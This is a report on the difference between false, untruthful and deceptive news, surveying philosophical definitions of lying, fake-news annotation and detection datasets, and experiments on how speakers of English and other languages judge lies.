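# False News, Untruthful News and Lies: Why Falsity Alone Does Not Show That News Is Deceptive

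## What is the difference between false, untruthful and deceptive?

False, untruthful and deceptive describe different faults in a news item. A false item does not match the facts. An untruthful item comes from someone who believes it is false, and a deceptive one comes from someone who wants readers to believe something false. These faults often occur together, as they did in 2016 when websites ran an invented story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. People commonly call all of them "fake news", but philosophers who study lying distinguish them. The distinction also matters to researchers who collect examples of fake news and build programs to detect it, because many of their collections record only whether a story was false.

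Suppose a local newspaper prints the sentence "The Harwick water plant failed its safety inspection on Tuesday." A reader could find out whether the sentence is false by checking the inspection result, without knowing anything about the reporter. The inspector's file would not show whether the reporter believed the sentence when writing it. Whether the reporter meant to give readers a false belief is a separate question about purpose, since a person can use a sentence they believe to plant an idea they don't. The table below keeps the sentence the same and changes only the circumstances behind it.

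| The story behind the sentence | Is it false? | Did the reporter believe it? | Did the reporter mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant failed, and the reporter passes on the news. | No | Yes | No |
| The plant passed, but a clerk misread the results to the reporter over the telephone. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The plant passed. The reporter knows this and wants to hurt the mayor. | Yes | No | Yes |
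| The reporter makes up the failure to hurt the mayor, unaware that the plant really did fail. | No | No | Yes |
| The plant failed only because a form arrived late. The reporter leaves out the form so that readers will fear the water. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plant passed, but a clerk tells the reporter that it failed over a late form. The reporter leaves out the form so that readers will fear the water. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
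| The sentence is an April Fools' joke that the reporter expects everyone to get, and the plant passed. | Yes | No | No |
| The sentence is an April Fools' joke that the reporter expects everyone to get, but the plant, unknown to the reporter, failed. | No | No | No |

A report can be any combination of false, untruthful and deceptive, so knowing two of the answers doesn't settle the third. Although the three are logically independent, some combinations are much more common than others in real newsrooms. In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield (2023) presume that journalists seldom tell the truth by accident while trying to deceive, and think that true reports that leave out something important are perhaps more common. A false story may well be some evidence of a lie, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the outlet makes honest mistakes, which a verdict of "false"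 doesn't show.

The reporter who makes up a failure that really happened is like the prisoner in Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The prisoner, held by the Spanish Fascists, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is with his cousins, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. According to the encyclopedia, the prisoner lied on the traditional definition of lying, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was, because deceiving someone in that sense means succeeding in giving them a false belief. From here on, "deceptive" instead describes the writer's aim, whether or not it succeeds. A "misleading" text is likely to give people a false belief, whatever its writer intended. The clerk's mistake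 over the telephone makes the report misleading but not deceptive.

Linguists have used the same eight combinations to study how people apply the word "lie". Coleman and Kay wrote a short story for each in 1981, and Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, put adapted versions to 120 Indonesian speakers. In one story, a girl who wants to miss a mathematics test tells her mother that she is ill, then finds to her surprise that she is. In another, a nurse who has confused two patients' charts names the wrong operation to a doctor. English speakers had treated the speaker's belief as the most important element of a lie, but Adha's respondents gave more weight to whether the statement was actually false. Both groups judged much the same stories, so they disagreed about which fault the word "lie" refers to.

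### Two uses of "untruthful"

The English word "untruthful" has a similar split in meaning. In everyday speech it often means only "not true". Merriam-Webster's *Untruthful* includes a definition for children, "not containing or telling the truth : false, inaccurate", with the example "untruthful reports". The Collins English Dictionary's entry *untruthful* (2012) gives two senses, one for a person given to lying and one for anything that diverges from the truth.

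Philosophers use the word more narrowly. For them a statement is untruthful when the speaker believes it to be false, and the facts do not come into it. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems*, uses "untruthfulness condition" for the part of the traditional analysis of lying that requires a person to say something she believes false. (A lie needs more than that, including an intention about the listener.)

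The difference between the two uses of "untruthful" matters when someone makes an accusation. Suppose a paper reports that a water plant failed an inspection, and a critic calls the report untruthful. The critic may mean that the plant passed, in which case the paper owes its readers a correction. The critic may also mean that the reporter knew the plant had passed, which is a much bigger problem for the editor. Because the same word covers both charges, a critic who has proved only the error can easily go on as though the dishonesty were proved too.

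From here on, this report uses "untruthful" only in the philosophers' sense, which allows a statement to be both truthful and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who states that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes it, he has spoken truthfully, even if there are no weapons. A statement can also be neither truthful nor untruthful. A reporter may print the sentence about the water plant with no view on whether it is true. That reporter deserves some blame, but is not untruthful, because he or she does not believe the sentence is false.

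### Misinformation, disinformation and "fake news"

Researchers' terms for these faults do not correspond exactly to the questions about truth, belief and purpose. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is information that someone spreads to mislead. Grieve and Woodfield compare this difference to the one between a falsehood and a lie, which is roughly right. Scholars disagree about whether disinformation must also be false. Zhou and Zafarani (2020), in *A Survey of Fake News*, define it as false, while Grieve and Woodfield count a true report with a deliberate omission as disinformation.

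Usage of "misinformation" varies as well. A review by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, found that academics had moved towards reserving the word for falsehoods that people spread unintentionally. In that sense, no single act of publishing can be both misinformation and disinformation. This report uses the wider sense from here on, so the reporter's lie about the water plant is both.

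According to the same review, one false story can change from disinformation to misinformation and back, depending on who is spreading it. The reporter who lies about the plant spreads disinformation, but a frightened resident who forwards the article to the neighbours does not intend to deceive them, although the words are identical. This makes it hard to sort articles into the two categories, because intention belongs to the act of writing or sharing, and the text alone may not show it.

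"Fake news" is the least settled of these terms. Dictionary.com's entry *fake news* dates the phrase to the early nineteenth century, in the sense of false or spurious news. The journalist Craig Silverman did much to spread its recent use. According to Washingtonian's *Trump Claims He Invented the Term Fake News* (2019), he began using it in 2014 while running a research project at Columbia University and made it a large part of his work at BuzzFeed News from 2015. In November 2016, BuzzFeed News published his comparison of Facebook users' responses to election stories during the critical months of the US presidential campaign. Zhou and Zafarani report that the twenty leading fake stories drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments, compared with 7,367,000 for the twenty leading stories from 19 major news websites.

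The phrase "fake news" reached the general public before anyone had clearly defined it. Caplan, Hanson and Donovan (2018), in *Dead Reckoning*, a study of how online platforms responded to fake news, point out that Silverman's first list included both AbcNews.com.co, a site imitating the name of a television network, and Breitbart, a far-right outlet that was not impersonating anyone. In their account, Trump and his administration used this vagueness to turn the phrase against news organisations that criticised them. Holan (2017), in *The media's definition of fake news vs. Donald Trump's*, reports that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had counted at least 153 times that Trump used the phrase since the start of that year, almost always in response to critical coverage, some of it accurate.

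The American Dialect Society (2018) voted "fake news" its word of the year for 2017 and defined it both as made-up or false stories passed off as journalism and as "actual news that is claimed to be untrue". Only the first meaning was current when the society considered the phrase a year earlier, according to Wordorigins' *ADS Word of the Year* (2018).

Trump's usage aside, most people who tried to define "fake news" agreed that it is false, but agreed on little else. PolitiFact defined it as "fabricated content that intentionally masquerades as news coverage of actual events", which includes a purpose. But VERA Files' *What is fake news?* (2017), a roundup by a fact-checking organisation, quotes the Oxford Learner's Dictionary definition, "false reports of events, written and read on websites", which doesn't mention what the writer knew or wanted. According to Holan, Facebook complained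 in April 2017 that people were applying the phrase to everything from hoaxes and parodies to simple misstatements.

Researchers who needed data also had a practical reason to settle on falsity. Zhou and Zafarani's broad definition, "Fake news is false news", plays down intention because, they say, the true intention is difficult to obtain and existing datasets hold little information about it. They also give a narrower definition that requires intention. Fact-checking organisations, however, had already published verdicts on claims and articles, which researchers could gather in the quantities that machine learning requires. Using these verdicts also let researchers avoid making highly contentious political judgements themselves, although Grieve and Woodfield object that this only ties the research to the fact-checkers' own policies, which are not always consistent or open to inspection.

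Intention is harder to establish. Caplan and colleagues write that a definition based on it requires "information not necessarily accessible". They cite Poe's Law, an internet adage that nobody can reliably tell a sincere post from a parody unless the author clearly signals the joke. They also describe a research project that defined fake news as "intentionally and verifiably false" but had no direct measure of intention. The project set out to detect fake news mainly from word counts, punctuation, links, images and patterns of sharing.

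A research team with several thousand articles and a limited budget can usually check the facts in them, but not what the writers believed or intended. However, checking a story may take a fresh investigation of the events, and some deceivers confess, as Jayson Blair did after fabricating articles for *The New York Times* in the early 2000s.

### How labels become data

Researchers use annotation to turn a definition into data. They collect texts and write guidelines listing the labels and when each one applies. Annotators then read the texts and choose a label for each. Often at least two annotators label the same text independently, so the team can see how much they agree and resolve any disagreements.

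MultiDis, a collection of nearly 2,000 English articles that *PCoT* (2025) introduced, is a fairly typical recent case. Its annotators' training ended with a trial round, which a fact-checking expert reviewed and discussed with them. A less experienced annotator and a supervisor then evaluated each article separately, and a supervisor reviewed both evaluations and assigned the final label. This took so much time that the team could guarantee only two independent evaluations per article.

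A detection program is trained on the finished collection of labelled texts. It adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on labelled texts it has not processed before and count how often its answers match the annotators' labels. The program never has access to the water plant or the reporter. If the labels are "true" and "false", the clerk's mistake and the attack on the mayor are both labelled false, while the scare story about the late form is labelled true, along with the honest news. A program could reproduce those labels perfectly and still be unable to separate a lie from an error. Grieve and Woodfield therefore warn against assuming that a system trained to identify false news would do equally well on deceptive news.

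One response, proposed by Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve (2025) in *Veracity and register in fake news analysis*, is to treat a fact-checker's label as a proxy for the news writer's intent rather than as an absolute measure of truth. This is reasonable where fact-checkers have mostly flagged hoax sites, because few of those stories are likely to be honest mistakes. The label would be a poor guide to intent for a local paper with a careless source.

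Another response is to have annotators label intention directly. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), annotators first judge how credible an article is, without seeing how experts have rated its source. They then label malicious intent only in articles they have judged to be disinformation, on the principle that credible content is by its nature free of such intent. This is a sensible way to save work on most news, but an annotator who found the story about the water plant credible, which is easy to do when the plant really did fail, would never reach the question of why the reporter left out the late form.

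## What turns an untruthful statement into a lie?

People often say things they believe to be false without lying. An actor playing Macbeth announces that he has killed the king, and a newspaper satirist writes that the mayor has put a duck in charge of the water board. Both statements are untruthful, but few people would call the actor or the satirist a liar. For most of the history of the subject, philosophers thought that what these speakers lack is an intention to deceive. Pepp quotes a version of the traditional definition by the philosopher Don Fallis, in which S is the speaker, H is the hearer and p is the claim that S makes. S lies to H if and only if:

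1. S states p to H.
2. S thinks p is false.
3. S intends the statement to make H believe p.

None of these conditions requires the statement to be false, and philosophers disagree about whether a lie must be. A lie also doesn't have to deceive anyone. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and so isn't fooled.

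Almost every analysis of lying starts by quoting Augustine, as van Ditmarsch (2011) remarks in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. In *On Lying*, written in about 395, Augustine says that a liar has a double heart, thinking one thing and saying another. He also says the liar's fault is the desire to deceive. He sets jokes aside because a joker's tone shows that he means no deceit.

Augustine then noticed that a speaker can have one of these two marks of a liar without the other. Suppose a man wants to keep a traveller off a road where he knows there are robbers. He knows the traveller never believes him, so he says that the road has no robbers, and the traveller stays away. A second man tells a distrustful traveller that there are robbers, which is true, hoping that he will take the road and fall among them. Only the first man lied if lying means choosing to say something false, and only the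 second if it means speaking with a will to deceive. Both lied if either is enough, and neither did if a lie needs both. Augustine did not choose between these answers. He said only that nobody doubts that willingly saying something false in order to deceive is a lie, and that whether anything else is a lie is another question.

The traditional definition counts only the undisputed cases as lies. In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mahon calls it the most widely accepted definition, but lists sixteen alternatives. He imagines a crime boss who secretly thinks that one of his henchmen is a police informant, and who tells the man that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. That looks like a lie, so Mahon's own alternative broadens the third condition to include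 an intention to deceive the hearer about what the speaker believes.

### What each condition excludes

A lie requires a statement, so deceptive behaviour alone is not a lie. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring to put people off is not lying. Nor is a newspaper that leaves out an awkward fact, so "lies of omission" are not lies on the traditional definition. Silence can count as a statement if people have agreed what it means. In a 1987 Californian case, a prospective juror called Eric Luis Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down when he should have raised it in answer to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and therefore as perjury.

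The statement also has to be addressed to the person it is meant to deceive. If two criminals know that the FBI is listening to their phone call and mention a false pick-up time, they are trying to deceive the agents, but on this definition they are not lying to them. This exception doesn't cover newspapers, because their readers are their addressees. Mahon, following Immanuel Kant, holds that a person can lie to the general public by publishing an untruthful report.

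Under the third condition, actors, satirists, novelists and people being ironic are not lying. The same is true of some polite untruths. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may mean only that she won't see him, and may expect him to understand this.

The traditional definition excuses actors, joke-tellers and satirists only because they don't intend to deceive, so any of them who does intend to deceive can be lying. An actor lies if he delivers a line about his short life to make the audience think he is really dying. A website lies if it labels its invented stories as satire in small print but hopes that readers will believe them. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a lie has to be an assertion and that nobody asserts anything in a play or a joke. They would have to decide whether a label that few readers notice stops the website's stories from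 being assertions.

### Lies that nobody is expected to believe

The most serious objection to the traditional definition is that some liars don't seem to want anyone to believe them. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* discusses two examples from the philosopher Thomas Carson. In one, a student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean has conclusive evidence against him but, for fear of lawsuits, punishes only students who confess. In the other, a man who saw a murder tells the investigator that he saw nothing, because the murderer has threatened to kill him if he talks. There is clear video evidence that he saw the murder, and he knows that the investigator does not believe him.

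Roy Sorensen, another philosopher, calls statements like these bald-faced lies. In one of his examples, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital during the Iraq war tells a journalist, "I see no uniforms", even though the journalist can see patients in uniform on the ward.

Most philosophers who write about the witness say that he is lying. But he doesn't seem to intend to deceive anyone. He wants to stay alive, and any false belief he caused would be a side effect. He also thinks he can't convince the investigator, and he can't rationally intend to do what he thinks is impossible. If he is lying anyway, the third condition is wrong, and something else must separate lying from acting and irony. Most critics of the traditional definition have proposed assertion, although they disagree about what it is.

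Carson thinks that liars warrant the truth of what they say, meaning that they guarantee, openly or by implication, that it is true. An actor gives no such guarantee. But Carson also says that it makes no sense to guarantee something without inviting or influencing others to believe it. Mahon replies that the student isn't inviting the dean to believe anything, since the dean already knows what happened. If Mahon is right, Carson's definition excludes his own best example.

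Jennifer Saul's definition of lying depends on whether speakers think they are in a setting where their words carry a guarantee of truth. She is unsure whether people in a totalitarian state are lying when they repeat official falsehoods that everyone knows are false. The same doubt would apply to a state newspaper that none of its readers believe.

The philosopher of language Paul Grice proposed several norms that people expect each other to follow in conversation, including "Do not say what you believe to be false." In *What Is Lying* (2009), Fallis used this norm to define lying as saying what you believe to be false when you believe that the norm is in effect. The norm is in effect in the dean's office but not on stage, so actors are not lying when they say their lines.

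Irony posed a problem for this definition. When Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that "Brutus is an honourable man", the norm applies, and he breaks it openly so that the crowd will understand the opposite. One of the revised definitions in Fallis's *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality* requires the speaker to intend to communicate something false. Antony does not intend this, but Fallis thinks that the bald-faced liar does, because the liar wants the others to accept what he said for the purposes of the conversation. Mahon doubts this, and suggests that some of these speakers are only using a euphemism, like the servant at the door.

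Andreas Stokke defines lying as saying something one believes to be false and proposing to make it common ground. A claim is common ground when everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation and believes that the others do too, even if they don't believe the claim itself. The student is lying by this definition because he wants himself and the dean to proceed as if he had not cheated. An ironic speaker is not lying, since he doesn't propose to make what he says common ground.

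But people also accept falsehoods for convenience. Two guests at a party may talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know he is drinking something else. That seems more like a shared pretence than an assertion, and the student's denial might be a shared pretence too. Keiser (2020) argues in *The Limits of Acceptance* that this approach still lacks a clear, non-circular way to test its predictions in disputed cases. Until it has one, she sees no clear advantage in it over Grice's view that to assert something is to intend the hearer to believe it.

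Other philosophers think that bald-faced lies do involve deception. Jennifer Lackey accepts that the student is lying but says he is also being deceptive, because he withholds the confession that the dean needs. Her unusually wide sense of "deceptive" includes concealing information. Fallis (2015) answers that bald-faced lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense. Lackey's sense seems too wide for journalism, because a newspaper that kept a source's name secret would then be deceiving its readers.

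Jörg Meibauer argues that the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, suggests that some bald-faced liars are making an irrational attempt to deceive, which is possible even if a rational attempt is not. Ishani Maitra denies that the student is lying. In her view, he only acts as if he were making an assertion. Viebahn is not convinced, because the dean could sensibly ask the student, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", while it would make no sense to ask an actor playing Macbeth that kind of question.

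Experiments with ordinary speakers give some support to the critics of the traditional definition. In 2013, Arico and Fallis described six bald-faced lies to participants, nearly all of whom said that the speakers were lying. But Arico and Fallis didn't ask whether the speakers meant to deceive anyone. Meibauer asked both questions in 2016, and his participants thought that the speakers were lying and intended to deceive. Those answers fit the traditional definition.

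In 2022, Krstić and Wiegmann tested a different kind of case. A murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio says that the man is not there, knowing that the police will see his nose grow and conclude that he is. Clear majorities of participants said that Pinocchio was lying and that he did not intend to deceive the police. Pinocchio resembles Augustine's first man, who says something false so that the traveller will believe the truth. However, Pinocchio also wants to hide what he is doing from the murderer, which may have influenced participants' answers.

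The dispute makes little practical difference for most news. A publisher who invents a story usually wants readers to believe it, so the story is a lie under any of these definitions.

### How sure must a liar be?

The second condition fits people who are certain they are saying something false, but reporters are often less sure. Suppose a reporter hears from an unreliable source that the Harwick water plant has failed its inspection. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance this is true, and prints it as fact. She doesn't believe the story, but she doesn't firmly believe it is false either.

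Her case depends on the difference between believing that a claim is false and not believing that it is true. Logicians write the first as B¬p and the second as ¬Bp, where p is the claim, B means "the speaker believes that" and ¬ means "not". The first can be called strong untruthfulness and the second weak untruthfulness. A strongly untruthful speaker with consistent beliefs is also weakly untruthful, but a speaker with no settled opinion about the claim is only weakly untruthful. "Untruthful" on its own still means the strong kind.

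Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether weak untruthfulness is enough for a lie. Seana Shiffrin thinks people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying. Van Ditmarsch would call them "bluffing", and he reserves "lying" for speakers who believe the opposite of what they say. Barry O'Neill, one of the logicians whose work Heidenreich reviews, calls the weak form "talking through one's hat".

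A choice between strong and weak conditions leaves out how confident the reporter is. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili compares four possible conditions, using the example of a politician who says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. The table applies the same conditions to the reporter, using Marsili's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that "probably" means 75 per cent confidence.

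| What a liar must think of the story | Is it a lie if she gives the story a 25% chance of being true? | And at 40%? | And at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false | No | No | No |
| It is at least probably false | Yes | No | No |
| It is more likely to be false than true | Yes | Yes | No |
| She does not believe that it is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carson proposed both the "probably false" condition and the "does not believe" condition, and Marsili proposed the one between them. (Marsili calls the "probably false" condition "strong", although it asks for less than outright disbelief.)

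Marsili's condition seems the best of the four. The reporter thought the story was more likely to be false than true and printed it as fact anyway, which most people would regard as dishonest. The "probably false" condition doesn't count this as a lie, but only because of where someone set the threshold for "probably".

The "does not believe" condition, by contrast, is too broad. It counts every bullshitter, who speaks without caring whether the words are true, as a liar. It could also count some ordinary journalism as lying. An editor who thinks an early report of an explosion is 70 per cent likely to be true may not fully believe it, and would then be lying by publishing it without qualification.

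The reporter could also have made a weaker claim. "The plant may have failed its inspection" expresses much less confidence than "The plant failed its inspection". Marsili therefore treats insincerity as a gap between how confident speakers are and how confident their words make them sound. If a politician thinks something is probably true, overstating it as certainly true seems worse than understating it as perhaps true, because the understatement can pass for caution.

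*Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of a lie as the degree of assertion minus the degree of belief. Suppose a flat statement has a strength of 1, a statement with "may have" has a strength of 0.5, and the reporter's degree of belief is 0.4. Her lie would have a degree of 0.6 if she made the flat statement and 0.1 if she used "may have". But a careful reporter who is 95 per cent sure of a story and states it flatly would still get 0.05, so without a cut-off, nearly everyone who makes a flat statement would be lying a little.

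### Lying and misleading

Some deceivers say only things they believe, like the reporter who left out the late form so that readers would fear the water. Saul gives the example of a dying woman who asks her doctor for news of her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true, but the woman would probably believe that her son is alive.

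Philosophers call the second answer misleading rather than a lie. In this debate "misleading" means misleading on purpose, so the doctor's true answer is also deceptive. It doesn't fit the traditional definition of lying because the doctor believes what she said.

Grice explained how a true answer can have this effect. He called what a speaker communicates in this way, without saying it, a conversational implicature. Hearers normally assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful. The woman wants to know how her son is now, and the doctor tells her how he was yesterday. A helpful doctor who knew of some change since then would mention it. The doctor mentions none, so the woman concludes that her son is still fine. The doctor can foresee this reasoning and relies on it.

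Politicians use the same method. Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", in the present tense, and meant people to conclude that there had never been one.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask how the speaker could answer an accusation of lying. The doctor could say, "I didn't lie. I only said that I had seen him yesterday." This may be a poor excuse, but it is consistent with what she said. If she had told the woman "He's fine", she would not have this defence.

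The test gives a less convenient result for figures of speech. A gardener whose tomato crop has failed tells a friend, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears." Her words don't literally mean that she had a good harvest, but she can't plausibly claim that she meant them literally. Viebahn concludes that she lied, and that people can sometimes lie through what they imply. Saul replies that people call this a lie only when they use the word loosely to mean any deception.

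Experiments have also examined whether ordinary speakers regard misleading implications as lies. Weissman and Terkourafi wrote fifteen short stories in which a speaker implied something that he or she believed to be false. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the speaker had lied, and they judged that the speaker had lied in only two stories. But when Reins and Wiegmann tested eight cases in 2021, seven had average ratings on the "lie" side of the scale.

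Wiegmann later found that part of the disagreement arose because some of the original stories had not made it clear that the speaker wanted to deceive anyone. He got the same result when he repeated the experiment with the same wording. He then added a statement that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the falsehood. The ratings rose for every story, and nine of the fifteen ended up clearly on the "lie" side.

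People call some misleading statements lies when they know what the speaker intended, although they usually give them lower lie ratings than plain lies. Newspaper readers are seldom told what the writer intended, so whether they call an accurate but slanted article a lie may depend largely on what they already think of the newspaper.

Reins and Wiegmann also asked whether the speakers had committed themselves to the falsehood, and the answers were closely related to the ratings for lying. This supports Viebahn's own definition, on which liars commit themselves to a claim they believe to be false, whether they state or imply it. The gardener does this, but the doctor chooses her words to avoid it. Pepp has objected that some people who merely mislead also seem to commit themselves. The definition will work only if someone can describe a kind of commitment unique to lies.

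Viebahn thinks that people can lie with pictures too. In August 1997 the front page of *The Mirror* carried an altered photograph in which Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the unedited photograph they were facing in different directions. Viebahn thinks it is fair to say that the newspaper lied to its readers. Even an unaltered photograph can be used to lie if someone presents it as a picture of something else.

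Viebahn and Wiegmann tested this idea in 2022. Participants rated faked or misattributed pictures as lies about as readily as false sentences. The study also included accurate pictures chosen to mislead, such as photographs of two people carrying boxes into a shared flat, sent to suggest that they were a couple. Participants' judgements of these were closer to their judgements of lying with pictures than to those of misleading with words.

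## Can a true statement be a lie?

By the traditional definition of lying, a true statement can be a lie, because none of the three conditions requires the statement to be false. Suppose a reporter makes up a failed inspection at the Harwick water plant to hurt the mayor, unaware that the plant really did fail. By this definition she lied, even though readers who trust her will have a true belief about the plant. A minority of researchers would add a fourth condition, that the statement must be false. In their view, the reporter only tried to lie.

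The two sides disagree only about liars who have the facts wrong. A liar who knows the facts says something false whenever she says something she believes to be false, so requiring lies to be false makes no difference in her case. The prisoner in Sartre's "The Wall" and the reporter are unusual because they were mistaken. Philosophers care about such cases because they bear on whether speakers fully control whether they lie. If belief and purpose are enough, the reporter lied as soon as she published, but if a lie must also be false, she can't know whether she lied until she sees the inspector's file.

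### Blame, usage and failed attempts

Augustine thought we should judge liars by what is in their own minds. He wrote that a man can say something true and still lie if he thinks it is false. Suppose two reporters each make up a story that a plant failed its inspection, without looking up the result, and only one of the plants actually failed. Both reporters did the same thing for the same reason, but one story happens to be true. James Mahon finds it peculiar that this kind of luck could decide whether someone is lying.

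The argument from blame doesn't show that a true statement can be a lie, because two people can deserve the same blame for different kinds of act. If two people each try to shoot a sleeping man and one gun jams, they may be equally wicked, but only one of them has committed murder. Anyone who thinks that lies must be false can still condemn the first reporter for trying to lie. Turri and Turri, who defend the falsity condition in *The Truth about Lying*, similarly say that dishonesty breaches trust just as much as a successful lie does.

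Ordinary usage gives the falsity condition more support. Turri and Turri point out in *Lying, Fast and Slow* that if a man lied about where Smith is and his listeners believed him, it seems to follow that they have a false belief about where Smith is. People accused of lying also seem able to clear themselves by showing that what they said was true. A newspaper accused of lying about the plant would publish the inspector's report, and most readers would consider the matter settled.

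But the report is a good defence mainly because most accusations of lying start from the claim that the statement was false. If the accuser then produced a message in which the reporter told a friend that she had made the story up, the report would do little to clear her. The inference about Smith has a similar explanation. Most liars know the facts, so most lies are false, and people can usually rely on this.

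Turri and Turri also appeal to the liar paradox. The sentence "I am lying right now" is puzzling partly because nobody seems able to say it truthfully, and they argue that the puzzle would disappear if lies could be true. This is weak support for a definition of lying, because "This sentence is false" creates the same puzzle without mentioning lying, so "lying" in the older version may just mean saying something false.

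Turri and Turri compare lying with telling the truth. A witness who tries to tell the truth but has the facts wrong has failed to tell it, and they argue that a witness who tries to lie but has the facts wrong has likewise failed to lie. But lying may be more like promising. A person who gives a promise has made it, whether or not she keeps it. A liar hopes to deceive, and English already has a separate word for that. The estate agent who couldn't fool a carpenter about a parquet floor lied without deceiving him. Similarly, the reporter failed to deceive her readers about the plant, but it doesn't follow that she failed to lie to them.

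### What English speakers say

In a 1981 study, Coleman and Kay gave participants several stories, including one about a girl who claims to be ill to avoid a mathematics test and turns out to be ill. Participants said whether each character had lied and how sure they were that other people would agree. The two answers were combined into a score from 1, for a confident "not a lie", to 7, for a confident "lie". The girl's average score was 5.16. Of 68 participants, 50 said that she had lied and 14 said that she hadn't. hellog (2016), a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes the study's full ranking of the elements of a lie, in which the speaker's belief that the statement is false came first, the intention to deceive second and actual falsity last.

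Turri and Turri thought this design was weak, because the stories differed in other ways besides truth and the participants knew the purpose of the study. For their own experiments, in 2015, they wrote a story much like Sartre's. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she really is. In another version he honestly says she is at her brother's house, which is false. The 170 American participants each read one version and answered one question, either whether Jacob had lied or whether he had told the truth. When Jacob was dishonest but right, 78 per cent said that he had lied or had not told the truth. When he was honest but wrong, 8 per cent did.

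Turri and Turri suspected that the question had skewed this result, which seems to refute the falsity condition. Participants who thought that Jacob had only tried to lie might still say that he lied, either because denying it would seem to excuse him or because they were answering from his point of view. A second experiment, with 167 participants, therefore offered more choices. Among those who read that Jacob was dishonest but his statement was true, 88 per cent chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and 5 per cent said that he had succeeded. In a third experiment, 80 participants decided whether Jacob "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied". Ten per cent said that he actually lied when his statement was true, compared with 90 per cent when it was false.

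Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in 2016 that the answer options had produced these results. For someone who thinks that lying depends on belief, trying to lie is practically the same as lying, so "tried but failed" makes little sense. Such a person might still choose it to report that Jacob had tried and failed to say something false. The researchers repeated both experiments with a few extra words in each option. Participants could now answer that Jacob had succeeded in telling a lie "although what he said turned out to be true", or that he had failed "because" it did. 72 per cent said that he had lied, and 81 per cent did so with the options from the third experiment.

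In another story, Jacob makes a promise and does his best to keep it, but can't. Participants were given the same kind of options, and most chose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had obviously made one. The wording seems to lead people to report whatever failure stands out in a story, which makes the 2015 figures poor evidence about lying.

Turri and Turri tried different wording in 2021. Karen's neighbour asks whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. She thinks they did but tells him they didn't, which is in fact true. Given a choice between "Karen lied" and "Karen didn't lie", 67 per cent of participants said she lied. The figure fell to 26 per cent when both options described Karen as thinking she had lied and differed only on whether she actually had. They concluded that the first wording had inflated the figure by leading people to answer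 from Karen's point of view.

Further experiments with Karen's story in 2023 undermined this explanation. Half of 300 participants were told to answer from their own point of view, using all the facts in the story. About 73 per cent said that Karen had lied, with or without this instruction. In another experiment, 266 participants chose the option saying that Karen "did not actually lie" and then had to classify their own answer. Of these, 58 per cent classified it as "Karen did lie". This is hard to understand unless they had taken "did not actually lie" as a remark about the facts.

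Wording can't explain everything Turri and Turri found, however. In one experiment, participants had to think for at least 30 seconds before answering a plain question about whether someone had lied. When the statement was false, 94 per cent said yes, compared with only 58 per cent when it was true. In another, participants described an untruthful statement in a single word of their own. When it was false, 58 per cent used "lie" or a related word, compared with 20 per cent when it was true. People who had to answer quickly also took longer over true statements, about 1.5 seconds compared with 1.3 for false ones.

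Turri and Turri now think that "lie" may work like "bird". Flight is central to people's idea of a bird, but they still count penguins as birds. Likewise, the typical lie is false, and people are slower and less willing to apply the word to a true statement. This account fits the evidence better than the view that a lie must be false, but it means that a true statement can be a lie. Whenever researchers asked plainly, most English speakers said that the mistaken liar had lied, although a sizeable minority disagreed.

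Young children seem to count a statement as a lie only if it is false. In 1990, Strichartz and Burton used puppet plays to compare children with 30 adults. Preschoolers and first graders went entirely by whether the statement was true, while the adults relied mainly on what the speaker believed. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) cite this experiment as evidence that falsity is essential to lying. The adults' answers are evidence against that claim, since about 70 per cent of them called an untruthful statement a lie even when it was true.

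### Speakers of other languages

The English results don't hold everywhere. Adha's Indonesian respondents gave the girl with the mathematics test an average score of 3.27, while averages in earlier studies of other languages ranged from 4.67 to 5.95. They gave 4.59 to the nurse who confused two patients' charts, though American, Arab and Hungarian respondents had all scored her below 3. An honest mistake seemed more like a lie to them than a dishonest statement that turned out to be true. Some explained that the nurse had pretended to know the answer, so they may have been judging her for bluffing.

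Adha's doctoral dissertation reviews similar findings for speakers of Japanese, of Tzeltal in Mexico and of Mopan Maya in Belize, all of whom gave more weight to whether a statement was false than to what the speaker believed. Translation may account for some of this. According to an analysis by Sakaba discussed in the dissertation, the Japanese word *uso* means roughly that what someone says is not true, without implying criticism. Japanese speakers may therefore agree with English speakers about lying but have been asked about a different idea.

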